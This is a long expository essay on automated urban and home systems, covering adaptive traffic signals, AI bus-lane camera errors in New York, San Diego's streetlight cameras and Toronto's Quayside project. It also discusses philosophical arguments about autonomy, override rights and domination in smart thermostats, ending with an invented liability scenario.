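A household can unplug a speaker or buy a different thermostat, but it cannot choose how the traffic signals on its street work. A city system makes one decision for everyone on the street, including visitors and children who cannot vote there. Residents can influence these decisions through elections, complaints and campaigns, but they cannot change the settings for themselves.

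### How an adaptive signal decides

Engineers traditionally ran traffic signals on fixed-time plans, calculated in advance from average traffic at different times of day. Such plans go out of date by about 3% a year as traffic patterns change, according to *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999), a leaflet from DETR, the British transport department of the time.

An adaptive traffic signal system measures traffic and keeps adjusting the signal timings. *SCOOT* (Hunt, Robertson and colleagues, 1981) describes one that British government researchers developed with three signal companies. More than 170 towns and cities were using it by 1999.

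SCOOT uses wire loops under the road to detect vehicles. Engineers place them at the far end of each street, well before the stop line, so that the data reach the computer before the cars reach the signal. The computer stores the average driving time from the loop to the stop line. It adds the cars due to arrive during a red light to a predicted queue, then subtracts them at a preset rate once the light turns green. The prediction can go wrong if, for example, a driver parks halfway down the street. If standing traffic covers a loop sooner than predicted, the queue is probably longer than estimated, and the program takes this into account.

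SCOOT can then adjust three settings. The cycle time is how long the signals take to go through all their stages once. The split is the share of the cycle during which each approach has a green light. The offset is the time between the start of green at one junction and the start of green at the next, which determines whether a group of cars can pass both without stopping.

| Setting | When SCOOT reviews it | Size of one change | Aim |
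|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Before each change of stage | 1 to 4 seconds | Relieve the most heavily loaded approach |
| Offset | Once per cycle at each junction | 4 seconds | Reduce queues and stops on adjoining streets |
| Cycle time | Every 5 minutes, or 2½ when traffic is building up | 4, 8 or 16 seconds | Keep the busiest junction at about 90% of capacity |

For the offset, the program compares the current timing with a slightly earlier one and a slightly later one, and picks whichever has the lowest score. In simplified form, it tries to

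minimise Σᵢ wᵢ × (qᵢ + k × sᵢ)

where

- i is each street leading to the junction in turn;
- qᵢ is the average number of vehicles queueing there;
- sᵢ is the number of times vehicles have to stop there in each cycle;
- k is the weight given to a stop compared with queueing;
- wᵢ is the weight given to that street, which is 1 unless the traffic manager favours it.

The average queue measures delay. If an average of five vehicles are queueing over one minute, the total delay is 300 vehicle-seconds. A higher k favours keeping traffic moving, which saves fuel. DETR says traffic managers can raise w for routes with many buses.

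Each change is small, but SCOOT makes many of them. With 50 junctions, three stages each and a 90-second cycle, it makes 6,000 decisions an hour about the split alone. About two-thirds leave the timing unchanged. No engineer approves the others, and a driver cannot tell that a light stayed green for two extra seconds.

Researchers tested SCOOT by driving instrumented cars along fixed routes in Glasgow and Coventry. Hunt and colleagues concluded that it reduced delay by about 12% compared with good, up-to-date fixed plans. SCOOT helps most when traffic is unusual. In a 1993 trial in Toronto, delays fell by 14% on average but by 61% after a baseball game.

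### Boston and Beijing

Google's Project Green Light uses the anonymised movements of phones, rather than loops in the road, to work out how a junction's signals run. It then recommends small changes, such as moving five seconds from one stage to another, and city engineers decide whether to make them. In Boston, which joined in 2024, engineers extended one green light by seven seconds and another nearby by three, according to Axios' *One fix for Boston traffic jams?* (2025).

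City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that, in an evaluation with the traffic data company INRIX, delay fell by 13.5% on average and unnecessary stops by 20% at newly retimed junctions. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, formerly the city's chief of streets, says in Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* that the city had acted on recommendations at more than a quarter of its 900 signalised junctions. It reversed the changes at about a third of those locations because they had not helped or had made things worse. If the published averages leave out the reversed changes, they overstate how good the recommendations are.

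Franklin-Hodge also explains that engineers can see effects the software does not consider. A longer signal cycle near a busy train station might help drivers but delay pedestrians, who are the street's main users. Google's system also doesn't analyse the whole network, so shortening one queue may lengthen another nearby.

AI agents have controlled the signals at 62 junctions in Beijing's Chaoyang district since June 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026). They act without waiting for an engineer. One agent looks for more than 30 kinds of problem, such as a queue spilling back into the previous junction. Another writes new timings, and a third sends them to the signals. The agents use data from navigation apps and roadside cameras. Traffic police used to watch the worst spots at rush hour and adjust the lights by hand.

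A driver who travels the length of Chaoyang Road and back outside rush hour passes 58 signals and now stops seven or eight times instead of 18 or 19. Delay at the main junctions fell by more than 15% on average. These results are for vehicles, and the article gives no waiting times for pedestrians. It also doesn't compare Chaoyang Road with similar roads that kept their old signals, so other causes may explain part of the improvement.

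Chinese cities are expanding AI traffic systems quickly. People's Daily Online's *上海でAIが1200か所以上の交差点の渋滞緩和に貢献* (2026) reports that AI is helping ease congestion at more than 1,200 junctions in Shanghai.

The gains in Boston and Beijing are about the same size as the one SCOOT achieved by 1981, although the three systems replaced different timings and nobody has compared them on the same streets. Green Light's clearer advantage is that Boston had it running within weeks, without digging up roads or connecting it to the signals. There is less evidence for other new methods, such as max-pressure control, which gives the green light to the traffic with the longest queue and the most room ahead. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) found that most studies of this method still rely on simulation and that large, long-term field trials are rare.

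### Whose delay counts

Better measurements cannot settle how much one person's wait should count against another's. Suppose 15 cars carrying 18 people approach a junction on one street while a bus carrying 40 people approaches on the other. Traffic on one street must wait 20 seconds for the other to clear. Ten pedestrians are also waiting to cross.

| Who waits 20 seconds | Vehicle-seconds | Person-seconds |
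|---|---|---|
| 15 cars with 18 people | 300 | 360 |
| 1 bus with 40 people | 20 | 800 |
| 10 pedestrians | 0 | 200 |

A system that counts vehicles will hold the bus, because that causes 20 vehicle-seconds of delay, while holding the cars would cause 300. Given the same traffic, sensors and forecast, a system that counts people will hold the cars instead, because that causes 360 person-seconds of delay rather than 800.

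A city can also keep counting vehicles but give a bus extra weight. The two choices tie when one bus counts as much as 15 cars. Cars carry 1.2 people on average, so to treat everyone equally, the city would need to count this bus as about 33 cars. With a weight of 5, this bus would still wait, even though the city could truthfully say that it gives buses priority.

A fixed weight for a bus suits only a typical load. Late in the evening, the same bus might carry six passengers, whose 20-second wait amounts to 120 person-seconds, so now the bus should wait. A more exact weight requires counting the passengers. A system that only minimised total delay could also keep one driver on a quiet side street waiting almost indefinitely while a steady stream of traffic passed on the main road. Cities prevent this by limiting the cycle time, accepting a higher total delay so that nobody waits too long.

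An engineer can calculate the effects of giving more weight to pedestrians or to vehicles, but choosing the weights means deciding whose time matters more. Franklin-Hodge writes that these trade-offs reflect values and policy choices, and that smarter AI cannot solve them. Boston, for example, guarantees pedestrians at least 20 seconds to cross a 45-foot (14-metre) street, however many cars are waiting.

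### Buttons that do nothing

The original SCOOT score counted only vehicles. Pedestrians may wait longer at a SCOOT-controlled crossing than they would if the crossing worked on its own, according to the Department for Transport's *Integration of Pedestrian Traffic Signal Control within SCOOT-UTC Systems* (2009). Pressing the button registers a request, but the system normally allows the crossing stage to begin only during one or two seconds of each cycle. With a 120-second cycle, a pedestrian who arrives at a random moment waits almost a minute on average. Running the crossing twice per cycle roughly halves the average wait.

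Newer versions of SCOOT can start the crossing stage early if traffic is light or people have waited a long time. This cut waiting times by almost 20% at the test sites, though it helps less when traffic is heavy. At junctions, the main way to reduce waiting is to shorten the maximum cycle, which delays vehicles more. The department calls that decision "a local policy matter".

Pressing the button at a British crossing influences whether the crossing stage runs, but most buttons in New York had no such influence. The New York Times reported in 2004 that the city had long ago disconnected most of its buttons as computers took over the signals, and that more than 2,500 of about 3,250 had no effect. The walk signal came on in every cycle whether or not anyone pressed the button. The city initially left the disconnected buttons in place but later removed many of them. In 2016 it told the newspaper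 that about 120 buttons still worked.

The dead buttons did not make pedestrians wait longer. An automatic walk signal may even be better than one people must request, particularly for somebody who cannot reach the button. But a pedestrian who presses a button and then sees the walk signal will reasonably think she caused it. If the wait is too long, she may press again instead of asking the city for a shorter cycle. The city could then wrongly assume she is satisfied, as a thermostat maker might when a cold resident leaves the dial alone.

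### From a photograph to a fine

City systems can fine people as well as make them wait at traffic signals. By October 2026, New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) had bus-mounted cameras on 76 routes to fine drivers who block bus lanes, block bus stops or double-park.

*Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (Rose, 2025) describes a camera that sits behind a transit vehicle's windscreen and films the street ahead. Software from Hayden AI identifies other vehicles and judges whether they have stopped where they shouldn't. The software also needs a map showing where and when parking is legal.

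Under the rules in the MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement*, a fine requires cameras on two different buses to record the vehicle. The vehicle must have been in a bus lane for more than five minutes, or at a bus stop or double-parked for more than two and a half. A city employee reviews the case before the fine goes out, and the owner can pay or request a hearing. On a newly equipped route, drivers receive only warnings for the first 60 days.

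The fine is $50 for a first offence and rises by $50 with each further offence within 12 months, up to $250. A driver with ten violations in a year would owe $2,000 in total.

### The tickets on East 79th Street

George Han, a dermatologist in Manhattan, began receiving tickets in 2024 for blocking the bus lane on East 79th Street, although he had parked legally each time. Three arrived on one day, and he eventually had about a dozen.

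Cameras on two bus routes, the M79 and the Bx35, wrongly fined about 3,800 vehicles, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. More than 870 of these vehicles were parked legally. The bus lane on 79th Street has gaps where people may park at certain times, and nobody had programmed the system to recognise them. The other drivers may well have broken the rules, but they should not have been fined because the routes were still in their warning period.

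A sighting by a second bus could not reveal the error about the legal spots. If both buses use the same faulty map, two sightings confirm that the car was there but not that it was there illegally. The second sighting does guard against errors from a blurred photograph or a driver who stops for a moment, since those problems are unlikely to recur several minutes later.

The human reviewers should have caught the mistaken tickets. One driver, Johnatan Cuji, pointed out that the photograph on his ticket showed his car outside the bus lane. New York's transportation department declined to explain how its reviewers had missed hundreds of such cases or to say how many people do this work. It said that the city's automated cameras of all kinds issue more than 40,000 violations a day and that a person reviews every one.

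At 30 seconds per case, reviewing 40,000 cases a day takes 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. If reviewers spent three minutes on each case comparing the picture with the parking rules for that stretch of kerb, the city would need 250 shifts a day. A quick check may be enough to confirm the number plate, but it is less likely to reveal that the map is wrong.

Han fought the tickets in court with little success. He received letters of apology only after a local television station reported his case. The MTA reversed all 3,800 violations and promised to refund anyone who had paid. Hayden AI told Rose that the problem "had nothing to do with the AI" and was a matter of configuration. That may be true of the image recognition, but drivers get the same fine whichever part of the system is at fault. If the fault was in the configuration, testing how well the software recognises parked cars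 would not have found it.

The MTA's cameras had issued more than 530,000 violations since 2019, so the known mistakes amount to about 0.7%. But the risk was uneven, because the faulty map never affected most drivers, while somebody who regularly parked in the same legal spot could get a ticket every time. A traffic officer who misread the sign would probably have made fewer mistakes before somebody corrected her.

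Drivers elsewhere are raising similar complaints. *LA couple fights $293 AI bus lane ticket* (Silva, 2026) describes a Los Angeles couple who say their dashcam video shows them turning into a garage when the system recorded them as parked in a bus lane. Without the dashcam, they would have had much less evidence. Boston's transit agency plans to start issuing its own $125 camera fines in January 2027.

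### What bus passengers gain

Cities keep adding cameras because a blocked lane delays everyone on the bus. When a car blocks a bus stop, the bus cannot reach the kerb, and a passenger in a wheelchair may be unable to board. The MTA told Rose that buses on camera routes were 5% faster and had 20% fewer collisions.

Quigley (2026), in *The MTA bus routes that slowed down*, confirmed an average speed gain of 5% across 67 routes but found that speeds had fallen by at least 2% on nine or more of them. The biggest drop was on the Bx20 in the Bronx, from 7.1 to 6.6 miles per hour, which the MTA blamed on construction on a bridge. Street redesigns can also speed up buses, so these before-and-after figures do not isolate the effect of the cameras.

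Some drivers avoid automated enforcement by illegally hiding their number plates. Quigley saw dozens of cars in the Bronx with towels over their plates or their boots (trunks) open. The share of vehicle images that the MTA marked as unreadable rose from about 7% in 2024 to 17% in early 2026. Dirty lenses and bad weather account for some of the unreadable images, but if hidden plates explain much of the rise, enforcement increasingly falls on drivers who leave their plates visible.

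In 2025 the cameras issued about 404,000 tickets for double parking, more than the 387,000 from police officers and traffic agents. Enforcing the rule so widely was a policy decision, and drivers could no longer rely on officers ignoring violations. Bus passengers, who had no control over those officers either, may well consider the change fair.

### Streetlights that became police cameras

Equipment for managing traffic can also identify the people in it. In Beijing's Haidian district, AI signals at 13 junctions in one area raised average speeds by about 21%, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). The same system follows vehicles from camera to camera, so if one camera misses a plate after an illegal U-turn, another can read it. Beijing announced both uses, while residents of San Diego learned only later that their city's equipment could also be used to identify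 people.

In 2016, San Diego's council approved a roughly $30 million project to replace thousands of streetlight lamps with LEDs and fit about 3,200 streetlights with sensors, including cameras. Officials presented the project as a way to save energy and collect data on traffic and parking. The energy savings came from the lamps and their controls, which did not require cameras.

In August 2018, police obtained footage from one of the cameras for a murder investigation. Most residents did not learn that police had access until the following year. By 2020, detectives had used the footage in hundreds of investigations, including some connected with that summer's racial justice protests. The recordings helped solve serious crimes, and police argued that they viewed footage only after a crime, not live. Campaigners objected that the council had never voted on a police camera network.

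The mayor ordered police access cut off in September 2020. According to local press reports, the cameras could not be switched off separately because they shared a power supply with the lamps. In 2022, the city adopted a law requiring council approval for surveillance technology. The following year, the council approved a new network of about 500 streetlight cameras for the police, with number plate readers. Opponents lost, but this time the council was voting on police surveillance and both sides could argue about it.

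Rob Kitchin, a geographer who studies smart cities, observes in Asian Scientist's *Keeping Smart City Algorithms Accountable* (2020) that cities usually consult the public about new buildings but treat a sensor on a lamp post as a technical matter. This may explain how the first decision escaped this kind of debate. A council that approves a purchase to save energy has not approved every later use of the equipment.

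### The abandoned district in Toronto

In Toronto, the argument came before anything was built. In October 2017, the public agency Waterfront Toronto chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a district called Quayside on 12 acres (5 hectares) of former industrial land. Sidewalk Labs proposed timber buildings, heated pavements and sensors that would help manage traffic, energy and waste.

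People walking through the district could not have clicked "agree" for each sensor. Sidewalk Labs proposed an independent trust to decide who could collect and use data from public spaces. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario who was advising the company, wanted every sensor to remove identifying details as it collected data. She resigned in October 2018 after learning that other companies in the district might not have to do this.

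Sidewalk Labs' June 2019 plan ran to more than 1,500 pages and proposed development well beyond the original 12-acre site. That October, Waterfront Toronto limited the project to the original site, and Sidewalk Labs gave up the data trust and accepted that existing public bodies would oversee the data. Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty during the pandemic. Opponents regarded this as a victory, but nobody can tell whether the project would have survived without the pandemic. The 2019 concessions are better evidence that public pressure worked, because the company made them while it still wanted to build.

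Toronto's residents had more influence than San Diego's because the company still needed public land and official approval. But those who took part could speak only for themselves, and most of Quayside's future residents and visitors did not yet know that the outcome would affect them.

### Which decisions people accept

Opinions about automated city decisions depend on the decision and the city. *Algorithmic City?* (Domaradzka, Widla and colleagues, 2025) draws on representative surveys in Singapore, Tallinn and Warsaw. Its conference abstract compares Singapore with Warsaw but gives no results for Tallinn.

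| Decision made by AI | Warsaw | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Public transport routes and timetables | Ready to accept | Not reported |
| Where to send more police patrols | Ready to accept | Not reported |
| Welfare | Much less accepting | More willing |
| Public investment | Much less accepting | More willing |
| Which demonstrations to allow or ban | Much less accepting | More willing |

In Warsaw, the dividing line may be how much a decision can harm one person or group. A badly timed bus is a nuisance for many people, but a wrong welfare decision can leave a family without money, and banning a demonstration silences people who may already oppose the government. Police patrols fit this explanation less well, since residents of a heavily patrolled area may be strongly affected.

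In both Singapore and Warsaw, people under 35 and better-off people were more favourable to AI, while people over 45 were less so. Respondents with a college education were more accepting in Singapore, but in Warsaw those with less education were. Domaradzka and colleagues believe their results indicate patterns present in smart cities worldwide, but such a large contrast between two cities is a reason for caution.

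The surveys also measured attitudes to AI decision-making in general, not to a particular system with a known error rate. For example, a person's acceptance of automated bus timetables does not show how long they would be willing to wait at a crossing so that a bus could go first.

### What automation changes

A city cannot ask every resident to consent to every decision. Drivers on crossing streets cannot all have a green light at once, and a junction would not work if each driver could veto the timing. Engineers and police officers made such choices long before computers did, often without consulting anyone. A fixed-time plan that an engineer drew up ten years ago is no more democratic than SCOOT, and it probably causes longer delays.

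Automation changes who makes the choices and how easily others can see them. *Smart cities* (Ziosi, Hewitt and colleagues, 2022) describes power moving from mayors' offices and council chambers to control rooms, where officials and companies process the data. In Rio de Janeiro, for example, a centre built by IBM combines live data from thirty agencies. Residents can see a new bus lane and complain to a councillor about it, but they cannot see whether the signal software counts a bus as five cars or thirty-three, and the councillor may not know either.

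Private companies, rather than city governments, make some of these choices. The navigation app Waze sends drivers through residential side streets to save them time, which has caused tension with the people who live there. Unlike the drivers, these residents did not choose to use the app, and they cannot vote out the company that runs it.

The same software could also make it easier for a city to choose openly, because it allows comparisons that weren't possible when police officers directed traffic by hand. Engineers can run a morning's recorded traffic through a simulation with a bus weight of 5, 15 or 33 and show the council how long drivers, passengers and pedestrians would wait under each.

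## Is a resident less free when the system chooses well?

Many of the failures described so far happened because a system chose badly, and better sensors, maps or models would prevent them. Suppose instead that a heating system predicts what a resident wants and lowers her bill, and she hardly ever overrides it. She may still have lost something. Delft Design for Values' *Design for Human Autonomy* (2025) asks more generally whether the autonomy of machines compromises the autonomy of people.

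Two imaginary thermostats run the same learning software in the same house, and over one winter both keep it at 20 °C by day and 17 °C at night. The first has a dial that overrides the software at once. The second has a dial that does nothing, and the resident must give a month's notice to leave the scheme. In either case, she agreed to the thermostat she has and would not have touched the dial all winter, so the temperature records are identical. If the second thermostat makes her less free, it must be for some reason other than the temperature of the rooms.

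### Freedom, autonomy and agency

Philosophers often separate freedom from autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, freedom concerns the ability to act without constraints, while autonomy concerns whether the desires behind the action are really the person's own. A thermostat dial that doesn't work limits a resident's freedom, because she could not get 22 °C if she wanted it. An app that slowly persuaded her to want 18 °C would leave her free to turn a working dial but might reduce her autonomy.

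Agency, as applied to homes, combines the two. A resident has it if she can act for her own reasons and her action changes what happens in the house. This differs from feeling in control. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, the people who wrote their own rules felt as much in control as everyone else but blocked the fewest unwanted actions.

### The case for delegation

*Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence* (Brey, 2006) describes an argument by David Tennenhouse, then a vice president at Intel, that a person surrounded by hundreds of networked devices cannot approve everything the devices do without becoming a component of the system herself. If the devices anticipate her needs, she can concentrate on things that matter more to her. Brey says she is supposed to gain control by giving it away.

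An automated thermostat saves little time. In Kane and Sharma's study, people living alone made 0.9 manual changes a day, or about 55 minutes a year at ten seconds per change. The larger benefit is that software can do things few people would do by hand, such as checking the price of electricity every hour of the night.

On the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy, such a resident may have lost nothing important. Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, argues that a person is autonomous when she reflects critically on what motivates her and identifies with it. The main condition on this process, which Vice (1999) quotes in *Personal Autonomy*, is that nothing, such as deception, may make the identification "in some way alien to the individual".

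On this account, a resident does not have to choose every temperature herself. She may care about a warm house, a low bill and evenings without fiddling with the controls. If she understands roughly how the thermostat works and wants it to choose for her, its choices serve her aims even on nights when she does not think about it.

Both thermostats can pass this test. Dworkin accepts that someone could autonomously decide to live at another person's command, so his conditions do not rule out a lock. A defender of delegation therefore has to add that the resident must be able to end the arrangement, because her circumstances change. She may have agreed to the schedule in October and be at home with a newborn in January. She can withdraw her agreement for one evening if the dial works, but if the thermostat is locked she has to wait a month, a large part of a winter.

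Agreement can also be sincere without showing much autonomy. Vice argues that some people meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still clearly fall short of autonomy. A domestic example might be someone whose partner has controlled the heating for years, and who now approves of having no say.

The delegation argument also depends on what "chooses well" means. Suppose one heating schedule would save the resident $60 a year and earn the electricity supplier $5, while another would save her $50 and earn the supplier $40. If the software picks the second, her bill still falls, and she will probably never override it. But she may have agreed to the system because she thought it would pick the first. Brey lists this among the ways people lose control, since a device's model of its user can also represent the interests of third parties. The foreword to Frischmann and Selinger's *Reengineering Humanity*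 warns that people can rarely tell whose interests an algorithm serves, because companies hide how it works. The resident might well accept the deal if the supplier told her about the $40, but if the supplier concealed it, her endorsement would rest on deception and fail Dworkin's test.

### Devices that nobody can overrule

In *Technology paternalism*, Spiekermann and Pallas (2006) introduced that term for situations in which people are subject to machines' autonomous actions. Their definition, which Nova (2008) quotes in *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions*, extends the ordinary idea of paternalism in two ways: machines act by themselves, and their programmed rules can become absolute, so that people can no longer overrule them. Spiekermann and Pallas assign responsibility to the engineers and marketers who make the products and the regulators who influence the design.

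They propose a "right for the last word", meaning that people should generally be able to overrule a decision made by technology and that designers should consider any exception very carefully. The thermostat with a working dial meets this standard. The locked one fails it however accurate it is, because a decision can be right about what is good for somebody and still be paternalistic.

The reason for the lock matters too. Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* gives the example of a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets, which is paternalistic if its purpose is to protect the rider. The Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld such a law partly because injured riders might need public support. Dworkin considered this argument dubious, but a different kind of reason. Similarly, a lock is paternalistic if its purpose is to stop a resident from wasting her own money. If it prevents a blackout, as Xcel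 said its own lock did, it restricts her for other people's benefit, and the company has to justify it on that basis.

The best reply to Spiekermann and Pallas is that some people would ask to be locked out of their own controls. A resident who turns up the heating whenever she is tired, and regrets it when the bill comes, might want a thermostat that refuses her after ten at night. The refusal would then be part of her own plan. Dworkin argues that rational people would agree to some restrictions on themselves. He also proposes that governments imposing such restrictions must prove the harm they want to prevent, and must use a less restrictive method if one exists, even if it costs more. By that standard, a thermostat company should first try showing the resident what the extra warmth will cost.

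People can also reject a restriction that is clearly good for them. American regulators required 1974 car models not to start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers objected so strongly that Congress abolished the rule the same year. Brey (2006) discusses this case in another essay about when it is right to steer behaviour through design. He also gives a gentler example, in which hotels attach a heavy weight to room keys so that guests will leave them at the desk, though guests can still take them out.

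Spiekermann and Pallas also saw a conflict between control and the ideal of technology that works unnoticed in the background, since people can only control what they can see. The conflict is mild for heating, because a resident can ignore a dial for months and still find it when she needs it. But she may hesitate to use it. Brey points out that even a device that does what people want can put psychological pressure on them, because overruling it means going against something that supposedly understands their needs.

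Residents still need manual control even when a system has a good record. Nova imagines a system that calls the emergency services because a grandmother has not opened her fridge for two weeks, when she is actually visiting her grandson. Software that learns from a resident's routine is least reliable when that routine changes, which is also when the resident most needs to overrule it.

### Steering the hand on the dial

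Even a working override can create a problem if the company influences when people use it. Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, distinguishes software that makes a decision from software that guides a person's decision by arranging what they see, and her argument concerns the second kind. It applies to the app in which a resident decides whether to reverse the thermostat's temperature change, but not to the thermostat making that change by itself.

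Yeung compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. Drivers can ignore either one, but the hump is the same for everybody, including an ambulance, while the app calculates a new suggestion after a missed turn, using the car's position and the current traffic. She calls the app's kind of influence a hypernudge. It adapts to each person's responses, returns data to the company for other uses, and draws on patterns across the population.

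The thermostats in the Californian experiments used a simple nudge, offering to make an override permanent if it saved energy. A hypernudging version would test different messages on each resident. It might show one person the cost of an extra degree, show another a comparison with the neighbours, and wait until a third had put the children to bed. It would then keep whichever message most often led that resident to turn the heating back down. Residents could still choose any temperature, but they would not know why they were seeing that message at that moment.

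Yeung doubts that consent solves this. She cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy a person encounters would take 244 hours a year, or about 40 minutes a day. Companies also collect data for purposes they have not thought of yet. Somebody who lets a company process her data has not agreed to let it deceive her. A cafeteria could put up a sign explaining that it displays the healthy food prominently so that customers will pick it, which would make the influence honest but probably also weaker.

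This objection counts more heavily against the thermostat with the dial, because the company can also influence whether residents override it. With the locked one, the company can steer only the decision to sign up. The lock is a cruder form of control, but the resident at least knows it is there.

How well this kind of steering works in homes is uncertain. Yeung's argument is conceptual, and her main examples are search engines and Facebook. Researchers dispute whether ordinary nudges work after correcting for publication bias, which is a reason to doubt her claim that hypernudging is extraordinarily strong, although messages tailored to one person could have a larger effect than ordinary nudges.

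Her critics can also reply that no screen is neutral, and that good design can help people decide. Binder and Lades (2014) propose "autonomy-enhancing paternalism", which aims to support people's ability to make autonomous choices. A thermostat could do this by showing that two more degrees this evening will cost about 80 cents and then leaving the resident to decide. One way to separate help from manipulation is to ask whether the message would still work if the company explained why it was there. A price would still work, but a warning that the software had timed for when the resident was too tired to argue probably would not.

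Yeung's deeper worry is that years of adjustment may change what people want. After three winters of app messages praising 18 °C, a resident may come to prefer it. That need not be bad, since people adapt to cooler homes for many reasons. Under Dworkin's condition, the preference would be her own if she still endorsed it after learning how the app had influenced her.

### Depending on somebody's goodwill

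The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he traces this idea to the Romans, for whom being free meant having no master. Their example was a slave whose kind master may let him do as he likes for years. The slave remains unfree because the master could change his mind at any time. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143* quotes Pettit's 1997 definition of domination as "a power of interference on an arbitrary basis". Power is arbitrary in this sense if its holder can use it at will, without having to justify it or consider the people it affects. Only an outside check on that power removes the domination, however good the holder's intentions are.

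Pettit's argument applies even to powers far smaller than a slave owner's, such as a thermostat maker's. Suppose the maker can disable the dial through a software update whenever it likes. The resident can then override the system only because the company has so far chosen to leave the dial working. The concern is realistic, since Octopus Energy changed the terms of its charging tariff for existing customers in 2026.

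On Pettit's account, a resident may be freer with a thermostat that the company can lock only within legal limits than with an override that the maker can withdraw, provided that citizens have some control over the law. The law might allow the lock only during a declared shortage, set a minimum temperature, and give residents a regulator to complain to. The company would still interfere with the heating, but not at will. Germany's limits on heat pumps and car chargers, which guarantee a minimum power supply, resemble this arrangement.

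Domination can also keep the override rate low. Xcel's Minnesota terms allowed the company to remove customers who overrode too many voluntary events, so a customer might put up with the heat to keep her place in the programme. Something similar can happen within a family. In the Loughborough trial, Jane got her warm towels only because her husband, John, was considerate. As his wife, she presumably had other ways to influence him that a tenant may not have with a landlord.

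The philosopher Jonah Goldwater defends the more familiar view that freedom means not being interfered with. He argues that Pettit's supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference, and that good regulation restricts people but protects them from worse interference. On this view, locking the dial already interferes with the resident, and Germany's limit takes some freedom from owners that may be worth giving up.

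The two views differ most over a thermostat maker that could disable the dial but never has. Pettit would consider the resident less free today. Someone who equates freedom with non-interference could answer that she loses nothing unless the company has already restricted her or is likely to. She can also replace the thermostat for a few hundred dollars, which gives the company a reason to treat her well. That is a good answer for a homeowner who can afford to do so. For a tenant or a family that cannot afford a new device, Pettit's account gives a regulator reason to limit the maker's power before anyone abuses it.

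### Losing the skill to step in

A practical objection also comes from *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Designers automate a process because human operators make mistakes, but they still expect the operators to take over when the automation fails, which is when the work is hardest and the operators have had little recent practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the most investment in training. A thermostat that residents rarely override could leave them similarly unprepared to take over.

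Homes differ from factories and cockpits, and the Loughborough trial is a weak test of whether automation erodes residents' skills. Jane and Keith both doubted that they could manage the heating without their partners, but neither had learned to use the new system, so they had no skill with it to lose. A proper test would be to follow households for several years and then ask them to run the heating by hand.

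Campaigners have made the broader argument without such tests. In *Technology Paternalism*, a speech for a German prize that shames privacy offenders, Tangens (2024) argues that people who always follow satellite navigation never learn to read a map or picture a city's rough layout. Tangens considers smooth, convenient technology more dangerous than technology that beeps at people, because nobody notices what they are giving up.

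The obvious reply is that turning a dial takes hardly any skill. Most people today couldn't keep a coal furnace burning overnight, but they are no less free, because they don't need to. If the maker provides a simple control that works without the software, a resident can go years without practice and still warm the house.

But residents also need to judge whether the system is serving them, which requires some idea of what a degree of warmth costs, how quickly the house cools and when electricity is cheap. Someone who has never had to think about these things cannot easily tell when the software has begun to favour the supplier, so her continued approval does less to justify delegation. She could learn some of this by running the heating by hand for a week each winter and comparing the bills, but the locked thermostat prevents her from doing so.

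### Where the verdicts differ

| View | Thermostat with a working dial | Locked thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Acceptable if she understands and endorses it | Acceptable only if she can also leave quickly |
| Technology paternalism | Acceptable | Wrong, apart from carefully justified exceptions |
| Adaptive steering | Wrong if the app secretly influences her overrides | Little to steer after she joins |
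| Domination | Less free if the maker can remove the dial at will | Depends on who controls the lock |
| Loss of skill | Little practice, but she can step in | No practice and no way to step in |

Better predictions would not change any of these conclusions, and they could leave residents with even less practice at choosing, because residents would override the system less often. The remedies are a dial that works, honest messages and a legal limit on what the maker can change later. With all three in place, the first thermostat takes away very little of the resident's freedom and makes her house more comfortable and cheaper to run.

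The locked thermostat makes the resident less free, even if it keeps her home at the right temperature all winter, because she could not have changed the setting if a child had fallen ill. But people give up some freedom in every lease and employment contract, and she may reasonably accept the lock in exchange for a lower bill if she knows the terms and there is a medical exception.

However, a resident's agreement covers only that resident. The engineer in Loughborough met every condition of the delegation view, because he understood his heating, endorsed it and could change it whenever he liked. But his pregnant daughter was freezing, and she had not agreed to the way the heating was run.

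## Who is liable when a home system acts for a resident and does harm?

Clara, an invented homeowner in an EU country, buys a new thermostat in January 2027 and enrols it in a demand response programme. In July 2028 her uncle Otto comes to stay in an upstairs bedroom. He is 78, has heart disease and diabetes, and has never heard of the programme. On a 36 °C afternoon, while Clara is at work, her electricity company remotely triggers an event that raises the setpoint from 23 °C to 27 °C for four hours. The thermostat is in the hall, which gets no hotter than 27 °C, but the west-facing bedroom reaches 33 °C. Clara comes home at six to find Otto confused and unable to stand. He spends three nights in hospital, and the heat also ruins €150 worth of his insulin.

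Three other companies were involved in the event. An aggregator picked the homes and sent the commands, and the thermostat's maker passed them on through its servers. A software company supplied the model that determines how far to raise each home's setpoint. The model had learned to make the largest changes in homes where residents rarely overrode them. Clara's house was one of these because it was usually empty on weekday afternoons.

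| Party | Decided | Knew | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara, the account holder | To join, and to put Otto in that room | Otto's health, and that the room gets hot | That an event was under way, because she missed the notice on her phone |
| Electricity company | To call the event and allow rises of up to 4 degrees | The forecast, and earlier complaints about hot bedrooms | Who was at home |
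| Aggregator | To include Clara's house | That the house warms up quickly | Who was at home |
| Thermostat maker | To use one sensor and notify only the account holder | That one sensor cannot measure other rooms | Where anybody slept |
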